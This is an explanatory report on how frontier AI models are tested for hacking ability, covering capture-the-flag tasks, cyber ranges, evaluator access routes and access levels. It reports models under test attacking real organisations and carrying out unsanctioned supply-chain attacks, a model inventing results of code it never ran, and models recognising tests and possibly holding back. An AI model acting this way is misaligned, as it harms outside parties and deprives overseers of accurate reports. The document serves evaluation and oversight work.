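# Security evaluations of frontier AI models: access, test conditions and the evidential value of vendor disclosures

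## What a security evaluation of an AI model is

A security evaluation of an AI model is a structured test of how well the model can break into computer systems, whether it does so unasked, and whether the safeguards around it stop people from using it that way. These models are general-purpose systems, such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT series, which most people use for writing, research and programming. Their programming ability creates the danger, because a model that can find a software fault in order to repair it can find the same fault in order to break in. Everyday use does not reveal how well a model can break in, so developers, the companies that train the models, test for it directly, usually before release. Some governments also run these tests.

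Developers act on the results of these evaluations. In April 2026 Anthropic did not release a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the general public because of its skill at cyberattacks. Fortune (2026) reported that the company instead gave the model to Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and other large firms for defensive work, along with roughly 40 more organisations that build or maintain critical software. Two months later Anthropic released one model under two names. Claude Fable 5, which anyone could use, came with classifiers, which are separate AI systems that watch for misuse and stop the main model from responding. When they detect a request about hacking, an older, weaker model answers instead. Claude Mythos 5, the same model without the cyber classifiers, went to a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers. The November 2026 versions, described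 in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), keep this split.

A developer may release a model with too little protection if a test understates the model's ability, or block people who meant no harm if the test overstates it. Anthropic tuned Fable 5's classifiers cautiously and acknowledged that they would catch some harmless requests, though the classifiers triggered in under 5% of sessions.

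When Britain set up its AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute (AISI), most testing of advanced models took place inside the companies that made them, and no outsider could verify the results. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gave this as one reason for creating a public body to test models. Another was that tests bearing on national security require very sensitive knowledge, which only a government can use. According to the same paper, the institute would not declare any system safe or take responsibility for release decisions, which stay with the developer.

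### One run, from prompt to score

A language model on its own only produces text. To test it as an attacker, an evaluator turns it into an agent by connecting it to tools such as a command line and letting it work through many steps. The connecting software, called scaffolding, passes the model's commands to a computer and returns the output to the model.

The standard exercise is the capture-the-flag (CTF) task, a kind of puzzle that human security specialists also train on. The task's author hides a piece of text, the flag, on a target machine, and the solver proves success by producing it. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024) recommends the format because it suits many skills and levels of difficulty and because a program can score it.

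In a hypothetical evaluation, an evaluator invents a company, Larkmoor Ferries, and builds a small booking website for it. The site has one deliberate weakness, behind which the evaluator places a file containing the flag, "grey heron 41". The website and the machine the agent will work from are both in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to limit what the agent can reach. The prompt tells the model that the company is fictional, that it may attack the site, and that there is a flag on the server. The model also has a token budget, a limit on how much text it may read and write in one attempt.

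The model writes a plan and issues a command to look at the site. It reads the text that comes back and chooses its next command. It spends some time on a page that turns out to be irrelevant, then finds the weakness some forty commands later. It opens the file and submits the three words. A scoring program compares them with the stored answer and marks the attempt as solved. If the budget had run out one command earlier, the score would have been zero. The evaluator then resets the machines and starts again, because the same model with the same prompt may take a different route. Four successes in five attempts is a success rate of 80% on this task, and the figure in a published chart is an average over many tasks.

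Each attempt also leaves a transcript, which records the model's reasoning, its actions and the replies it received. The score shows only whether the attempt succeeded, so an evaluator has to read the transcript to learn whether the agent got in through the intended weakness, or why it got stuck. Reading transcripts is a large job. For example, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review that covered 141,006 runs.

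A CTF tests one skill at a time, but a real intrusion involves dozens of steps across many machines, so evaluators also build cyber ranges. AISI describes its ranges as simulated networks of machines, services and vulnerabilities, which experts arrange into a chain of attacks that starts after the attacker has gained a foothold. One of them, "The Last Ones", simulates a corporate network. The full attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. Because the steps come in sequence, evaluators can also see how far a model got before it failed.

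### Ability, tendency and safeguards

The ferry exercise is a capability evaluation, which measures what a model can do when asked. A propensity evaluation measures what the model tends to do when nobody has asked for the harmful act. A safeguard test measures whether the released product's refusals and filters hold against someone determined to bypass them. The British founding paper of 2023 listed these as separate subjects, and they require conflicting test conditions.

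To measure a model's ability, an evaluator removes whatever might limit its performance. This usually means disabling the cyber classifiers, which is known as safeguards-off testing, and sometimes also using a helpful-only model, a version without the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. These tests cannot show how the product on sale would respond. They also reveal little about tendency, because the evaluator instructed the model to break in. With the classifiers on, a score of zero could mean that the model lacks the skill or that a filter stopped it.

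Anthropic ran cyber tasks on Fable 5 with the classifiers active, and the model made no progress on them. This result doesn't measure the model's ability, because Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic described as having the strongest cybersecurity capabilities in the world. It is some evidence that the safeguards work, but not much, because nobody in that test tried to get round the filters. Anthropic commissioned other tests for that purpose. Participants in an open competition with rewards, which ran for more than 1,000 hours, found no universal jailbreak, meaning a general method of defeating the safeguards. AISI made progress towards one in a brief initial session.

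Tests of tendency need a situation in which the model could do harm but has not been told to. In September 2026 AISI published such a test of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In simulations, the model carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which reach victims through software they install, more often than OpenAI's earlier models had. A capability test can also produce evidence about tendency by accident, as happened in 2026 when models under test attacked real organisations. Such evidence is hard to interpret because capability tests aren't designed to measure tendency.

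### What a success proves, and what a failure does not

If the model takes the flag from the ferry company once in five attempts, by breaking in rather than through some shortcut, then it can do that task with those tools and that budget. Five failures establish much less, because the budget may have been too small, the scaffolding may have been poor, or the model may have refused to try. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) state the general rule in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, which is that evaluations set a lower bound on what a model can do and never an upper one.

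On the CyberSecEval 2 benchmark, for example, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the software flaws of one common type. When other researchers gave it better scaffolding, the same model exploited 71% of them on the first attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts. The first result understated what the model could do by a factor of twenty, and nothing in the first test indicated this.

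Even a successful result supports only limited conclusions. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, reports that the model was the first to finish the test range "The Last Ones". AISI concluded that it could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks on its own, once someone had given it access. AISI declined to say whether it could beat a well-defended network, because the range had no human defenders or defensive software and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI was equally cautious about a failure. Mythos Preview did not complete a second range, which centred on the systems that run industrial machinery, but it got stuck in the section made up of ordinary office computers, so the result showed little about its skill with industrial systems.

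A model's failure on a test can count as evidence against the risk of misuse, even according to Barnett and Thiergart, Machine Intelligence Research Institute researchers who are sceptical of relying on evaluations for safety. Their condition is that the evaluators must be better than any likely attacker at drawing out what the model can do, for instance because they can retrain it or use a version that does not refuse. Evaluators keep that advantage only while nobody steals the model. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that current evaluations meet this standard, but evaluators can work towards it, and a failure after a large budget, good tools and expert help deserves more weight than a failure after one quick try. AISI evidently agrees, since in November 2024 it published a template for arguing that a system lacks offensive cyber capabilities. More effort by evaluators does not reliably solve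 the harder problem of a model that recognises a test and underperforms on purpose.

In the other two kinds of test, finding a problem is also stronger evidence than finding none. One working jailbreak shows that a safeguard can fail, while 1,000 hours of testing without one show only that those testers found none in that time. A single unprovoked attack in a simulation reveals a tendency, but a clean record may only mean that the model detected the simulation.

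### From chat questions to simulated networks

AISI has tracked the hacking ability of models since 2023. Its staff first questioned chatbots, then used CTF tasks and later ranges. It published its first results in May 2024, and around that time the best models could barely complete beginner-level cyber tasks. Anthropic says its own cyber evaluations began in February 2025, when it ran Claude Sonnet 3.7 on Cybench, a set of 40 CTF challenges.

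In a talk the same month, *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) explained that the institute had already stopped adapting public CTFs and begun to build its own ranges. He said the public puzzles were unrealistic, were too simple for advanced systems, and left out the monitoring that a real defender would have in place.

AI models have improved faster than the tests used to evaluate them. AISI measures progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete, counted in the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and in May AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had substantially exceeded even that trend. The institute could not yet tell whether this was a new trend or a single jump.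 Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* noted that the newest models were also starting to exceed what existing tests could measure. Evaluators responded with harder tests. Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5 included two benchmarks in which a model must find new vulnerabilities in software, and AISI said its future ranges would simulate hardened networks with active monitoring and defenders who respond.

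### Who runs the tests

The developer's own staff do much of the testing. They know the model best and can run any version of it at any time, but they work for the company that wants to sell it.

Developers also hire contractors. Irregular, a security firm, builds test environments for Anthropic and helps run them. Anthropic says such partners provide more varied scenarios than it could build alone and an independent assessment of its models. That independence is limited because the developer is the contractor's customer. Irregular has also worked with the British institute on a study of how large a token budget cyber tests need.

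METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, was involved in the events of 2026 mainly as a reviewer. After Claude models broke into real systems during tests, Anthropic began talks with METR about an outside review.

Two government institutes do most of the public testing. AISI took its present name in February 2025 and has tested models before release since the winter of 2023–24. Its American counterpart began as the US AI Safety Institute and in June 2025 became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It has since been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but it did most of its published 2026 work as CAISI. Its remit includes unclassified evaluations of abilities that could threaten national security, such as the ability to carry out cyberattacks. ExecutiveGov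 reported that by May 2026 the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, and that developers frequently supplied models with reduced safeguards or none. That month it added Google, Microsoft and xAI to the companies whose models it would test before release. Cybersecurity Dive called the plan the US government's most significant attempt yet to get ahead of such threats.

CAISI is a small body for that task. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, put its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's. The report added that CAISI had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. However, NIST lists a draft guide from the centre that is open for public comment until February 2027. CAISI works through voluntary agreements and AISI is not a regulator, so before release they can test only what a developer agrees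 to hand over.

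## How evaluators obtain a model, and on what terms

Evaluators get access to models by six routes, which differ mainly in how early testing can start and how freely the evaluator can report the results. The table shows the usual terms for each route, though individual agreements vary.

| Route | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays | Earliest start | Who may publish | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
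| Testing inside the company | The developer | The developer | During training | The developer | The developer |
| Paid contract | The developer | The developer | Before release | The developer; the contractor if the contract allows | Either party |
| Voluntary agreement with a government institute | The developer and the institute | The government | Before release | The institute, within the agreement's terms | Either party, or a government that intervenes |
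| Vetted-access programme | The developer, sometimes with its government | The developer or the participant | Before general release, or instead of it | The participant, within the programme's terms | The developer |
| Public interface | The evaluator | The evaluator | Release day | The evaluator | The developer, by closing the account |
| Downloadable weights | The evaluator | The evaluator | The day the weights appear | The evaluator | Nobody, once the evaluator has a copy |

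### Inside the company and under contract

A developer's own staff can start testing earliest, on checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training), and can test again whenever the model changes. Some of this testing has to happen well before release, because a company's employees are usually the first people to use a new model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes a review that takes place before the company deploys a model internally. Outsiders cannot start or repeat such a review. They learn what the developer puts in its system card, the document that reports its tests at release, and whatever else the law requires it to disclose.

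Under a paid contract, the developer brings in outside skill but keeps most of the control, since it picks the firm, pays the fee and sets the start date. The contract also determines what the firm may publish. The commercial tie limits the independence of a contractor such as Irregular, and the public never hears about the firms the developer decided not to hire. The results may still be sound, but "an outside firm tested this model" is weak reassurance unless the firm was free to publish a bad result.

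Paying evaluators by result gives them a stronger incentive to find flaws. In Anthropic's open competition on Fable 5's safeguards, participants could earn rewards by breaking the filters. Their failure to find a general method is therefore stronger evidence than a clean report from a reviewer whose fee did not depend on the findings.

### Agreements with government institutes

AISI describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as a voluntary collaboration. In December 2025 it added a memorandum of understanding on research with Google DeepMind. Such a memorandum normally states intent and is not an enforceable contract. A partnership with Microsoft followed in May 2026, covering tests of high-risk capabilities and safeguards, and research on how society can withstand the effects of AI. Some of this access extends beyond the models to the monitoring systems that developers run internally,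 and in July 2026 AISI published early lessons from attacking those systems.

AISI's evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 shows what such an agreement can produce. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April, but ordinary customers could not test it. According to the law firm Stephenson Harwood, AISI had early access and could compare the new model with older ones on equal terms. AISI published its results the same month. They include scores, numbers of attempts and token budgets but not the terms of access, so readers cannot tell whether Anthropic saw a draft or could have objected to one.

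An institute may also receive a version of a model that customers do not, and it negotiates for that version separately from access to the model. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that AISI tested Mythos 5 with the public release's cyber safeguards disabled.

In the United States, CAISI has agreements with at least five developers. It announced the first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, and has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to the trade publication MeriTalk. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the agreements provide for testing before and after release. Staff from other parts of government may take part, and some of the work can happen in classified settings.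 By May 2026, CAISI had evaluated some advanced models that were still unreleased.

A second American channel opened that summer. On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which told several agencies to build a classified test of cyber ability and to design a voluntary framework around it. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" receive it, under rules that include nondisclosure. The order sets no minimum period, and it rules out any reading that would create a compulsory licence or clearance for new models.

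The administration finished designing the tests by early August. An official did not immediately say which measures the government would use or how it would report results, according to Rozen's *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still not public in September. A developer that takes part can therefore truthfully announce that the US government has tested its model, while customers and researchers cannot find out what the test involved or what it found.

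The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) makes the related criticism that, under the order, the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert is in a position to catch a mistake. Secrecy about the test itself is easier to defend, because publishing a test of offensive skill would help attackers and let developers train towards it, but these reasons do not justify hiding who checks the testers.

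### When a government steps in

In September 2026, American authorities showed that a third party could interrupt a voluntary agreement between a developer and an evaluator. Early that month, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI. According to Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, this was the first time the institute had missed the pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported that AISI would not get these models either until American authorities had tested them.

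Two days after the launches, Politico explained why, reporting that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to withhold new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. In *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, Stan (2026) reports a senior official's explanation that the government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models. A British official confirmed the report. The request had no published legal basis, but Anthropic appears to have complied.

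By 11 October the administration had reversed the request, according to a Telegraph report summarised in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The request did not stop all of AISI's work on new American models, since the institute published its test of GPT-6 Astra on 28 September. Still, it was a sharp change from April 2024, when the British and American institutes agreed to test models jointly and share access to them. Later that year they published joint pre-release evaluations of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and of OpenAI's o1.

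### Access for defence and access for testing

Vetted-access programmes give outsiders access to powerful models to help protect computer systems. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic supplied Mythos Preview to what Airbus Protect (2026), a security consultancy, calls a limited group of defensive partners, including Microsoft and JPMorganChase. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) puts the size of the initiative at more than $100 million. OpenAI's counterpart, Trusted Access for Cyber, places fewer restrictions on cyber work for security professionals the company has vetted than for ordinary users.

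At first, developers chose the participants. The executive order invites them to choose jointly with the government. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by July 2026 the administration was dictating which companies could have new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The Federation of American Scientists objects that the government has published no criteria for a trusted partner, so nobody can check whether a firm qualifies. It proposes that NIST write criteria based on what an organisation does.

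A defender and an evaluator can learn different things from running the same model. Suppose a bank in such a programme spends a month using a model to search its own payment software. The search produces 30 suspected flaws, and the bank's engineers confirm 22. The bank can properly report those figures, along with how serious the flaws were, how much staff time the checking took, and how many of the flaws its older tools had missed.

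The bank cannot say what share of its flaws the model found, because nobody knows how many there were. The exercise also does not show whether a cheaper model would have found the same 22, or whether the model could turn those flaws into a working intrusion, which is a different skill from spotting them. It provides little evidence of what the model would do without instructions.

AISI's results for Mythos Preview include information that the bank's report would lack. The institute built the range "The Last Ones" itself, so it knew that a complete attack took 32 steps. Mythos Preview finished all 32 in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16. All those attempts had the same maximum token budget, so readers can tell how much better Mythos Preview did and under what conditions.

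A participating bank, for example, could get closer to this standard by running an older model on the same software with the same budget, then having engineers check both sets of findings without knowing which model produced them. The evaluation would be small but useful because it would use real software. The programme's terms would have to permit it, and the bank's staff would have to spend time on an experiment that wouldn't itself fix any vulnerabilities.

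Participants also have good reasons to withhold information. If the model finds a flaw in widely used software, publishing the details before a fix exists would help attackers. Executive Order 14409 therefore set up a clearinghouse where government and industry can confirm such flaws and coordinate fixes. Because details are withheld, public accounts of defensive programmes tend to appear late and omit the most informative cases.

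Participants can also have self-interested reasons for silence. One that wants access to the next model has little to gain from reporting that this one disappointed. Some also have wider interests. Amazon and Google are investors in Anthropic, and Google and Microsoft develop their own models. Praise from a partner in a developer's announcement is evidence that a customer the developer chose found the model useful, but it does not measure how dangerous the model is.

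A developer's decision to restrict a model does not show how dangerous the model is. Anthropic's handling of Mythos Preview suggested that it was far ahead of all other models, but within weeks AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could also complete one of AISI's simulated attacks from start to finish. Epoch AI reports that sceptics argue GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. Comparing the two models was possible only because testers had access to both.

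### Routes that need no permission

Once a developer puts a model on sale, anyone can test it through the chat product or the paid API. Evaluators pay the ordinary price, choose their own tasks and decide what to publish. However, the developer can close an account that breaks its terms of use, and an evaluator running simulated attacks may look much like a real attacker.

This route has a serious weakness for cyber tests, because the evaluator is testing the product's safeguards as well as the model. Fable 5 passes requests about hacking to an older model, so an outsider who ran cyber tasks on it could get a score that partly reflects the older model.

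The public interface is still the right place to test what customers use. AISI wrote in 2024 that it regularly ran its tests on publicly available systems to build a baseline for judging new ones. It also suggested testing again after release when a developer adds new tools or lets customers retrain a model, since either change can increase what the model can do. Pre-release access does not cover these later changes.

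Downloadable weights give an evaluator the most freedom. The weights are the numbers that training produces, and an evaluator who has them can run the model on their own machines without outside filters and retrain it to remove its refusals. The developer cannot take the copy back. Governments use this route to evaluate foreign models. In July 2026, for example, AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models at cyber tasks.

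The most capable models, however, are not available this way. AISI found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed like leading closed models from four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. An evaluator who had no dealings with developers could therefore study fairly recent abilities, but only months after companies had begun selling closed models with similar abilities.

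### Whether voluntary access compromises the evaluator

When access is voluntary, an evaluator that wants to test a developer's next model needs the goodwill of the company whose current model it is judging. Without making any threat, the developer can provide the next model late or not at all. An evaluator that expects this may soften a finding or avoid an awkward test, and readers would see no sign of it. In its 2024 account of independent testing, AISI said that outside evaluators often draw their legitimacy from having no conflict of interest, including when they choose which risks to test, but voluntary access puts pressure on that independence.

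AISI's record gives some reassurance, because it has published findings that an institute protecting its access above all else would have had reason to withhold. On 4 August 2026 it reported that Mythos 5 had taken unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations during one of AISI's tests, which embarrassed both Anthropic and the institute. Its September finding that GPT-6 Astra had carried out unsanctioned attacks reflected just as badly on OpenAI.

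Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 about a month after the August report, but the White House request is a better explanation than retaliation. The request also applied to OpenAI, and Anthropic had limited Mythos 5.1 to American organisations in general. Anthropic and AISI also kept working together, and on 23 October they published separate analyses of the incident. Even so, readers cannot tell from published criticism whether an evaluator left other criticism out.

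Defenders of voluntary access reply that the realistic alternative is no access. Without Anthropic's cooperation, AISI could not have tested Mythos Preview in April, and the public would have had only the developer's account and its partners' impressions. CAISI could not have examined unreleased models. Developers also often remove safeguards for these tests, which evaluators cannot get them to do through a public interface.

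The reply is convincing about the tests that took place, but it does not address the complaint that developers, and now governments, influence which tests take place. An institute that depends on them has something to lose by publishing criticism, so its criticism deserves more trust than its favourable results. Readers of a favourable result should ask who chose the tasks and who could have blocked the report. The absence of a report, as with Mythos 5.1, is not evidence either way about the model.

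Public funding frees an evaluator from depending on developers' fees, but it can make the evaluator dependent on the government. Two former officials told the Associated Press that staff at the publicly funded CAISSI (formerly CAISI) had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. ABC News, which carried the story, quotes critics who fear that officials could alter or mute the centre's findings to suit the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring it more influence and money. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cites a report in The Information that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and answer to two presidential advisers. One of the advisers, Sean Cairncross, is the National Cyber Director, whose office had asked developers to hold models back from Britain. Both accounts rest on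 unnamed sources.

The Federation of American Scientists proposes giving part of the American testing process to federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. They already have secure facilities and working relationships with the agencies, which would still make the final decision. The proposal would put a technically qualified body between the developer and the NSA, but would add some time to the process. Under a voluntary framework, the research centres could still assess only the models that developers agreed to submit.

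## Which version of the model, what information and how much time

A developer that agrees to submit a model still has to decide what to give the evaluator. The evaluator may get the model for a week or a month, in a version that refuses dangerous requests or one that does not, with a lot of background information or almost none. Any of these arrangements can lead to a published finding of "no dangerous ability", but the finding is much stronger evidence under some than under others.

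### Four versions of one model

The released product is the model together with everything the developer puts around it, such as standing instructions, classifiers and, for Anthropic's Fable models, an older model that takes over flagged requests. Testing the product shows what a customer, or an attacker with a customer's account, could get from it, but the result depends on the settings. Anthropic found that Fable 5 made no progress on cyber tasks in a mode that blocks flagged requests, whereas in ordinary use Claude Opus 4.8 answers them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that the classifiers fired consistently on all the cyber evaluations, so Fable 5.1 performed almost exactly like Opus 4.8.

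Anthropic promised to tell users whenever a request fell back to the older model, but *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that professional testers could not readily tell which model they were getting. On one benchmark, ProgramBench, the fallback rate was 100%.

The same model with its classifiers off still has its safety training, so the results of testing this version depend on both its capabilities and its tendency to refuse. Anthropic's published cyber scores for Mythos 5.1 come from such a test.

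In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed incidents in which Claude models under test broke into real organisations. Anthropic states that the models ran without the usual classifiers and monitoring, but that they kept their safety training and were not helpful-only versions. The incidents are therefore evidence that safety training alone did not stop the models in those circumstances. They are much weaker evidence about the product on sale, because the models were tested without its classifiers. Anthropic says that the safeguards on its generally available models would have blocked the behaviour, but its account includes no test of this.

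A helpful-only model also lacks the safety training, so evaluators can use it to measure what the model can do when it doesn't refuse. If it fails a task, they can largely rule out unwillingness as the reason. It is unsuitable for studying how the product tends to behave, because it lacks the training that shapes that behaviour. Anthropic used a helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 for some automated chemical and biological tests, where its normally trained models tend to refuse, but not for its cyber tests.

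Testing an early checkpoint shows what the model can do at that point in training, while the developer still has time to change its plans, but the finished model may be more capable. In November, METR (2026) published observations on Claude Mythos 5.2 that dated from 23 September, almost seven weeks before release, and came from an early snapshot.

AISI's tests of two checkpoints, both called Claude Mythos Preview, show how much results can change with a later version. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that the newer checkpoint finished the range "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts in May, while the version tested in April had managed three. Luck could explain that difference, but the newer checkpoint also finished the industrial range, "Cooling Tower", in three of ten attempts. No model had finished that range before.

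The phrase "without safeguards" does not identify the version either. Anthropic's system card describes the helpful-only version as having no safeguards and, one paragraph later, says the same of Mythos 5.1. Yet Mythos 5.1 refused malicious coding requests about as often as other recent Claude models, so it must have kept some safety training. Readers who see the phrase in a report should check whether it states that the evaluator removed the filters, the safety training or both.

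### Three aspects of access and three levels

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) separates three aspects of access. Model access is what evaluators can do with the model. Model information is what the developer tells them about it, and the time frame is how long they have before release.

Access to a model has three levels of depth. With black-box access, an evaluator can send the model text and read its output, sometimes including its chain of thought. Grey-box access also lets the evaluator see part of the model's internal workings and retrain it on their own examples. With white-box access, the evaluator can inspect and alter all of the model's internals.

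Combining the three aspects gives three access levels, AL1 to AL3. Each level includes what the level below it provides.

| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Black-box queries; checkpoints; helpful-only versions; chain of thought; a switch for the classifiers | Retraining on the evaluator's data; control over how the model picks its words; the probability of each word; the classifiers' responses | All internals; retraining towards a goal the evaluator defines; the classifiers themselves |
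| Training information | Excluded sources; dual-use topics in the data; subjects of the safety training | Nothing | Detailed contents of the data and how the developer selected them |
| Information on the product | Standing instructions; tools and permissions | Non-public tool configurations; settings used when the model runs | Design of the developer's scaffolding |
| Developer's own tests | Statements about the results, including conflicting ones | Detailed description of the methods | Full reports and transcripts |
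| Information on safeguards | List of safeguards; design and performance of the filters | Nothing | Filter thresholds; safety datasets; access rules for staff |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |

The levels are meant to clarify a vague rule. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice asks developers that sign it to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, which may mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues match AL1, AL2 and AL3 to those three standards. This is their own interpretation of the code, and it relies on public information about what companies provide, so they warn that actual practice may differ.

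They suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for a significant jump in ability, and AL3 for a step change or when the release decision depends on the result. They consider developers clearly able to provide AL2 today. AL3 is more speculative because, as of January 2026, no outside evaluator had piloted white-box methods on a closed model. The evidence for those methods comes from open-weight models.

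*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), published the same month, uses the same black-, grey- and white-box scale and adds "outside-the-box" access to source code, training data and internal test results. According to the paper, access beyond black-box is highly limited, and developers decide whether to grant even black-box access.

Real arrangements do not fit the levels neatly. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had black-box access with visible reasoning for 10 business days, half the AL1 minimum. Outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had one week. But METR also received scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of Anthropic's staff, which in places is more than AL1 requires. METR was assessing the model's ability to do AI research, not its hacking skill. It ran only a few tests of its own and relied mainly on the supplied information and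 on what it knew of earlier models. The supplied information made a ten-day assessment possible, but it also made METR dependent on the company it was assessing.

### The errors that each kind of access catches

Most of the relevant errors are false negatives, in which the test misses a dangerous ability the model has. The easiest way to look for them is to read the chain of thought. It can show that the model decided not to help, or that it found the right approach but was stopped by a broken tool. With only a score, both cases would look like inability. However, a model may leave things out of its written reasoning. Of the models Anthropic has tested, Mythos 5.1 is among the most capable at controlling what appears there, which Anthropic takes as weak evidence that it may be harder to monitor.

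Internal activations, the numbers a model computes while it processes text, offer a partial check on the written reasoning. Anthropic's staff used a tool that turns activations into plain-language descriptions to examine transcripts of Mythos 5.1 that monitoring had flagged. In one coding session, the model could not run code, yet it reported that one of its two game strategies had won decisively in its runs. The tool's output described this account as invented. In other cases, the activations suggested that the model took the situation to be a test, although it never wrote this.

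The descriptions are interpretations, and most of these transcripts came from an early snapshot. Still, an evaluator with only the chain of thought could not have made the comparison.

An AI judge found internal signs of test awareness that shaped a concrete choice in 43% of the transcripts from Anthropic's behavioural audit of Mythos 5.2, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), the LessWrong user cheema objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The objection is fair, because a model that behaves better when it suspects a test makes the audit too reassuring, and readers cannot correct for this from the percentage alone.

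Information about training mainly helps evaluators catch false positives, where a high score reflects practice on very similar problems and not general skill. Mythos 5.1 did markedly better than earlier Claude models on a contest in training a small language model, and METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had optimised the model for tasks of that kind. A detailed account of the training data would help to settle such a question. Training information can also help evaluators choose which abilities to test, for instance if the developer reports that a lot of material on one kind of attack got past its filters.

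The developer's own results help an outside evaluator notice a weak test. If the developer's staff got the model to do something that the evaluator could not, the evaluator's tools or budget were probably inadequate. How much this helps depends on how much the developer shares. According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI once assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. That assurance is useful, but it is one sentence from an interested party. Full reports would also show whether the developer had tested the model only with its safeguards on, which can make a model look less dangerous than it is.

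Evaluators with three weeks or less usually cannot design new tests, build their own scaffolding or repeat runs that went wrong. Extra documents are of little use to a team with no time to read them. More time does not replace deeper access, because some hidden flaws remain very hard to find from the outside. Long testing can also make the results less accurate, because the developer may keep changing the model, and after 20 business days the version under test may differ from the one released.

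### One negative finding at three levels

Suppose an evaluator gives an unreleased model 20 tasks, each requiring it to break into a well-defended simulated company network. The model attempts each task ten times and never succeeds.

At AL1 the evaluator can rule out the simplest explanations for the model's failure. The classifiers were off, so no filter blocked the model. A helpful-only version also failed, so refusal was not the cause. The chains of thought show real effort and no broken tools, and the developer states that its own results do not conflict with these. The evaluator can then report that, in four weeks and with its own prompts and scaffolding, it could not get the model to break into these networks. Someone with better scaffolding might still succeed. The model might also have an ability that a little retraining would bring out, or it might be holding back without revealing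 this in its reasoning.

AL2 lets the evaluator look for near misses. If a task depends on a single decision that the model gets right 2% of the time, there is about an 82% chance (0.98¹⁰) that ten attempts will all fail. An evaluator who could only count successes would need about 150 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing one. With access to the model's word probabilities, the evaluator can estimate the 2% directly.

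The evaluator can also retrain the model on solved examples of similar tasks, and can copy the developer's methods where they were better than its own. If the model still fails, the evaluator can report that modest retraining does not produce the ability. This matters because someone who stole the model could retrain it too. Barnett and Thiergart would trust a failure only if the evaluator is better than any likely attacker at drawing out what a model can do. An AL1 evaluator may meet that condition for ordinary customers, but hardly for an attacker who has a copy of the weights.

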